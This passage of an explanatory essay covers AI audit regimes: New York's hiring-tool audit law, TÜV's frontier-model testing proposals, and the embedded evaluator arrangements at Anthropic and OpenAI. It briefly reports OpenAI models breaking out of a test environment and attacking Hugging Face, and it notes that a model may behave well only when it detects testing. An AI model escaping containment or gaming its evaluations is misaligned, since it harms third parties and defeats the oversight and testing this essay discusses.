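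*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted the required notices to applicants. Employers have much discretion in deciding whether the law covers their tools, so those that did not post these documents were not necessarily breaking it. Nearly all published audits gave ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

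The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city agency had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied mainly on complaints, which are a poor way to find offenders because rejected applicants rarely know about the tool. It had received only two complaints in two years, and three quarters of the state's test calls to the city hotline never reached the agency.

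The New York rules require the auditor to be independent, but they leave the employer to decide whether its hiring tool needs an audit. A public register of hiring tools, with employers required to explain any exemption they claim, would probably have helped more than stricter rules for auditors.

### The TÜV proposal for the most capable models

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Das Informatik-Magazin's *Trial, Error, Trust* (2026) cites the incident as a reason for reliable test procedures. It also notes that companies have been able to sell models whose workings they can't explain, which makes the work of auditors and supervisors harder.

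In September, TÜV-Verband called for mandatory tests of especially powerful models before they enter the market. Authorities could run the tests themselves or commission independent testing organisations. Having authorities commission the tests would address the problem seen in Gujarat, provided that developers could not choose their tester. The association also wanted more resources for the Commission's AI Office and for Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute.

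TÜV AI.Lab and TÜV-Verband set out a fuller plan for evaluating frontier AI models in a November whitepaper. According to *Frontier-KI*, an article in the German IT magazine *manage it*, they want models evaluated during development, before release and in operation. Testers would examine a model's abilities together with its safeguards and conditions of use. Organisations with expertise in power plants or vehicles would assess how models are used in them. Europe would also build its own capacity to test models from elsewhere. TÜV-Verband's *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten* also calls for a binding international framework.

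The division of labour is sensible because an inspector who understands pressure vessels can judge what happens if an AI agent opens the wrong valve, while a specialist in language models can judge how likely the agent is to be tricked into opening it. The plan is still a political demand. The AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, with additional duties for models that pose systemic risks, but it does not require the tests that the TÜV organisations propose.

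### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have begun to give outsiders access voluntarily. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six evaluators now work at the company, which cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026) but can require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

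OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show that the terms differ considerably.

| Evaluator | Team and duration | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require redactions |
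| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | OpenAI can request redactions; information from staff needs its confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected evaluations and safety documents | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only internally |

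Transluce takes no payment and will give the full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This lets readers tell whether Transluce found no problems or lacked the access to look for them.

The rule on staff interviews is more troubling. Under terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. But if an employee described a skipped safety test and no record of it existed, the public might never learn the details. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but an evaluator could achieve much the same by asking a second employee and giving the company time to reply.

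OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. Transluce says its access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the programme far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the choice of evaluators. He makes a partial exception for Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers and whose role he compares to contract work.

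### A finding without its evidence

METR's first large assessment under the new approach shows how much redactions can matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

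METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, which makes their estimate of the acceleration hard to check. On the main benchmark measure, other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. Readers have to trust METR's judgement about where in that range the true figure lies.

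A reviewer's right to publish is a poor measure of how much the public will learn. The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but redacted nothing. The later team had stronger publication rights but lost most of its best evidence, probably because deeper access had brought it closer to commercial secrets.

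Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee for business and science, asked for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the information could help other developers, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. This seems a fair compromise, since rivals would learn nothing if the committee kept the copy secret. Giving a second technical team the same access would be better still, because members of parliament are unlikely to redo the analysis.

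### The dispute over mandatory audits

Supporters of outside audits argue that developers cannot credibly judge themselves while they compete to release the next model. METR's work gives them some support. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can also put the same questions to competing developers, which a company's internal auditors could not do. METR did this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

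Sceptics doubt that outside bodies have the necessary skills. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong, for example when a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. Few traditional inspectors have that experience. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Public money could build up these skills, but a law that took effect before there were enough testers would lead to long queues or superficial tests.

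Specialists with the skills to audit AI systems are often close to the companies that build them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. He cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also considers METR too small and points out that Anthropic can end its access. The objection about access is the strongest, and only a law or a contract that Anthropic cannot cancel would remove it. METR's candour makes its reports more credible, but readers should still want a second evaluator from outside the same social circle.

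Secrecy is a legitimate concern too. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for access to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Stolen model weights would be far more serious. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and computers, and Gomez and colleagues suggest time limits and different levels of access for different auditors. These measures protect secrets during the audit but do not settle how much the auditor may publish afterwards.

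Auditors and developers both have financial interests in how AI is audited. The TÜV companies sell tests and certificates, so mandatory audits would bring them business. TÜV-Verband's *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, discloses the association's efforts to influence how the AI Act is applied. Accenture, a consultancy that evaluates Anthropic, could also expect more work from mandatory audits. METR, a nonprofit, took no payment for its assessment at Anthropic, but it received free use of the company's models and raised funding commitments of about $71 million within six months. Mandatory audits would also increase demand for its expertise. Developers avoid costs and delays if audits stay voluntary.

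The hardest objection is that nobody has agreed on a pass mark for general-purpose models. The weld network can fail an audit because someone has decided how many cracked sections are tolerable. For a general-purpose model, regulators would have to decide how much help with a cyberattack is too much, and how sure a tester must be that the model cannot give it. Until they do, auditors can hold developers to the thresholds they set themselves, as METR did. This prevents a company from quietly ignoring its limits, though it can still set lenient ones.

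In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, US developers pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic notes. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI says its embedded assessments fulfill its commitments under the accord, and he finds this plausible.
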